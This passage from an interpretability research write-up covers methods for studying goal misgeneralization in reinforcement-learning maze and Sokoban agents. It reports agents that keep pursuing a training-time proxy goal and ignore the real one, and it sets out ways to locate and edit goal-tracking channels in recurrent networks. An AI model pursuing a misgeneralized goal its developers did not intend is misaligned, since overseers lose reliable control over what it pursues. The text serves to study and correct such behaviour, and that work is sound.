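In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the cheese task in JAX, a library for fast numerical computing. Their mazes are 15 × 15, with the cheese usually in the top-left corner. They varied the share of training mazes that had the cheese elsewhere. With standard training, the agent still ignored displaced cheese unless such mazes made up around 10% of the total. Methods that look for mazes with the highest regret, the gap between the agent's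 score and the best possible score, prevented this when only 1% of mazes had displaced cheese, and sometimes when even fewer did.

The main experiments measure the agents' returns but not their activations. A channel search could compare agents that share a network design but differ in how reliably they pursue cheese. If an agent that ignores displaced cheese still has channels that track it, the difference in behavior must come from how later layers use those channels.

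Tracking alone would be even weaker evidence here than for the original mouse, because the input is a stack of true-or-false grids instead of a colour picture, so the network doesn't have to recognize the cheese from its colour. Nearly all the evidence would have to come from ablation and retargeting.

### What to redo for a new agent

The layer number used for the maze network doesn't carry over to other agents. An experimenter should compare several layers, for instance with probes for the goal's position, and work out how much of the image each activation can depend on. Some agents may have no suitable grid of activations. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that navigates a grid written as text in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They decoded a coarse map that included the goal, but the model encodes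 the map non-linearly, so looking for a single readable channel would be a poor way to start.

The mapping from squares to activations needs its own calculation. For the mouse, scaling positions by 16/25 is good enough. Brown and Young's network doesn't pad the edges of its grids, and simple scaling fails. Its last convolutional layer has 12 × 12 positions, eight pixels apart, and each maze square is 16 pixels wide. Numbering squares and positions from 0, the centre of square *k* falls at position

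$$q(k)=\frac{16k+8-18}{8}=2k-1.25$$

Square 1 is therefore centred near position 1, whereas scaling by 12/8 would put it at position 2. Squares 0 and 7 are centred outside the grid, although activations at the edge can still respond to objects there. The Sokoban offsets show that a network can learn to store information a square or two away from where it applies, so even a correct calculation needs checking.

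The strength of the edit doesn't carry over either. The experimenter should choose it on one set of mazes and report the results on another. In a small grid world, *Policy Gradient Steering* similarly chose the strength using only validation data. It also fixed the layers to edit in advance and included random edits for comparison. A channel edit still needs to be compared with an equally large change to another channel. If the maze has a second object that the agent ignores, the experimenter can also run the same test on that object.

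### When the agent has memory

A recurrent agent carries activations over from one step to the next, so a single edit can persist, which it can't do in the mouse's network. But the agent keeps receiving images of the real level, and these may overwrite the edit.

Taufeeque and colleagues showed that planted information can last long enough to change a decision. They started the Sokoban network with two partial routes in its memory, with full lengths of 13 and 7 squares. When each route was missing its last two squares, the network completed both and chose the longer one. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one was missing two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to take whichever route connects first and most strongly, which is normally the shorter one.

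To measure persistence, an experimenter could record the images from an ordinary run and feed them to the network twice, making one edit at step *t* in the second run. If *A* is the activation at the edited square in the unedited run and *A*′ its value in the edited one, the share of the edit that remains after *k* steps is

$$m_k=\frac{A'_{t+k}-A_{t+k}}{A'_t-A_t}$$

A value near 1 means the edit persisted, and a value near 0 means the network overwrote it at that square. The effect may have moved to other channels or squares, so the action probabilities need recording as well.

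Sometimes an edit should stop partway through an episode. Bush and colleagues blocked the short route throughout the episode, but stopped adding the direction vector once the agent or box had made the move, because after that the vector would have represented another visit or push that they didn't intend.

The timing of an edit also matters because the plan may be unfinished. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks of different depths and found that a four-layer model starts with more complete plans, while a two-layer model catches up over the next few steps. The same edit could therefore work at step 5 and fail at step 1. If the network runs several ticks per move, the experimenter must also choose which tick to edit.

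Some measurements from the maze need changes for a recurrent agent. A field of arrows needs one set of action probabilities per square, but a recurrent agent's probabilities also depend on how it reached that square. The comparison should instead run the agent with and without the edit from the same saved memory state. Memory also complicates activation patching, because a donor's activations include traces of its past moves. Matching the number of steps taken, as well as the target's position, would remove one source of difference.

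Changing the weights avoids the question of persistence, because the change applies at every step. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* takes this approach with a recurrent agent that learns a model of its environment. It reports that parts of the network with as little as 0.16% of the parameters retain full performance, and that edits based on them succeed 90% of the time on average. However, a weight edit affects every level the agent plays, so it is better suited to making a lasting change in behaviour than to testing what one channel holds at one moment.
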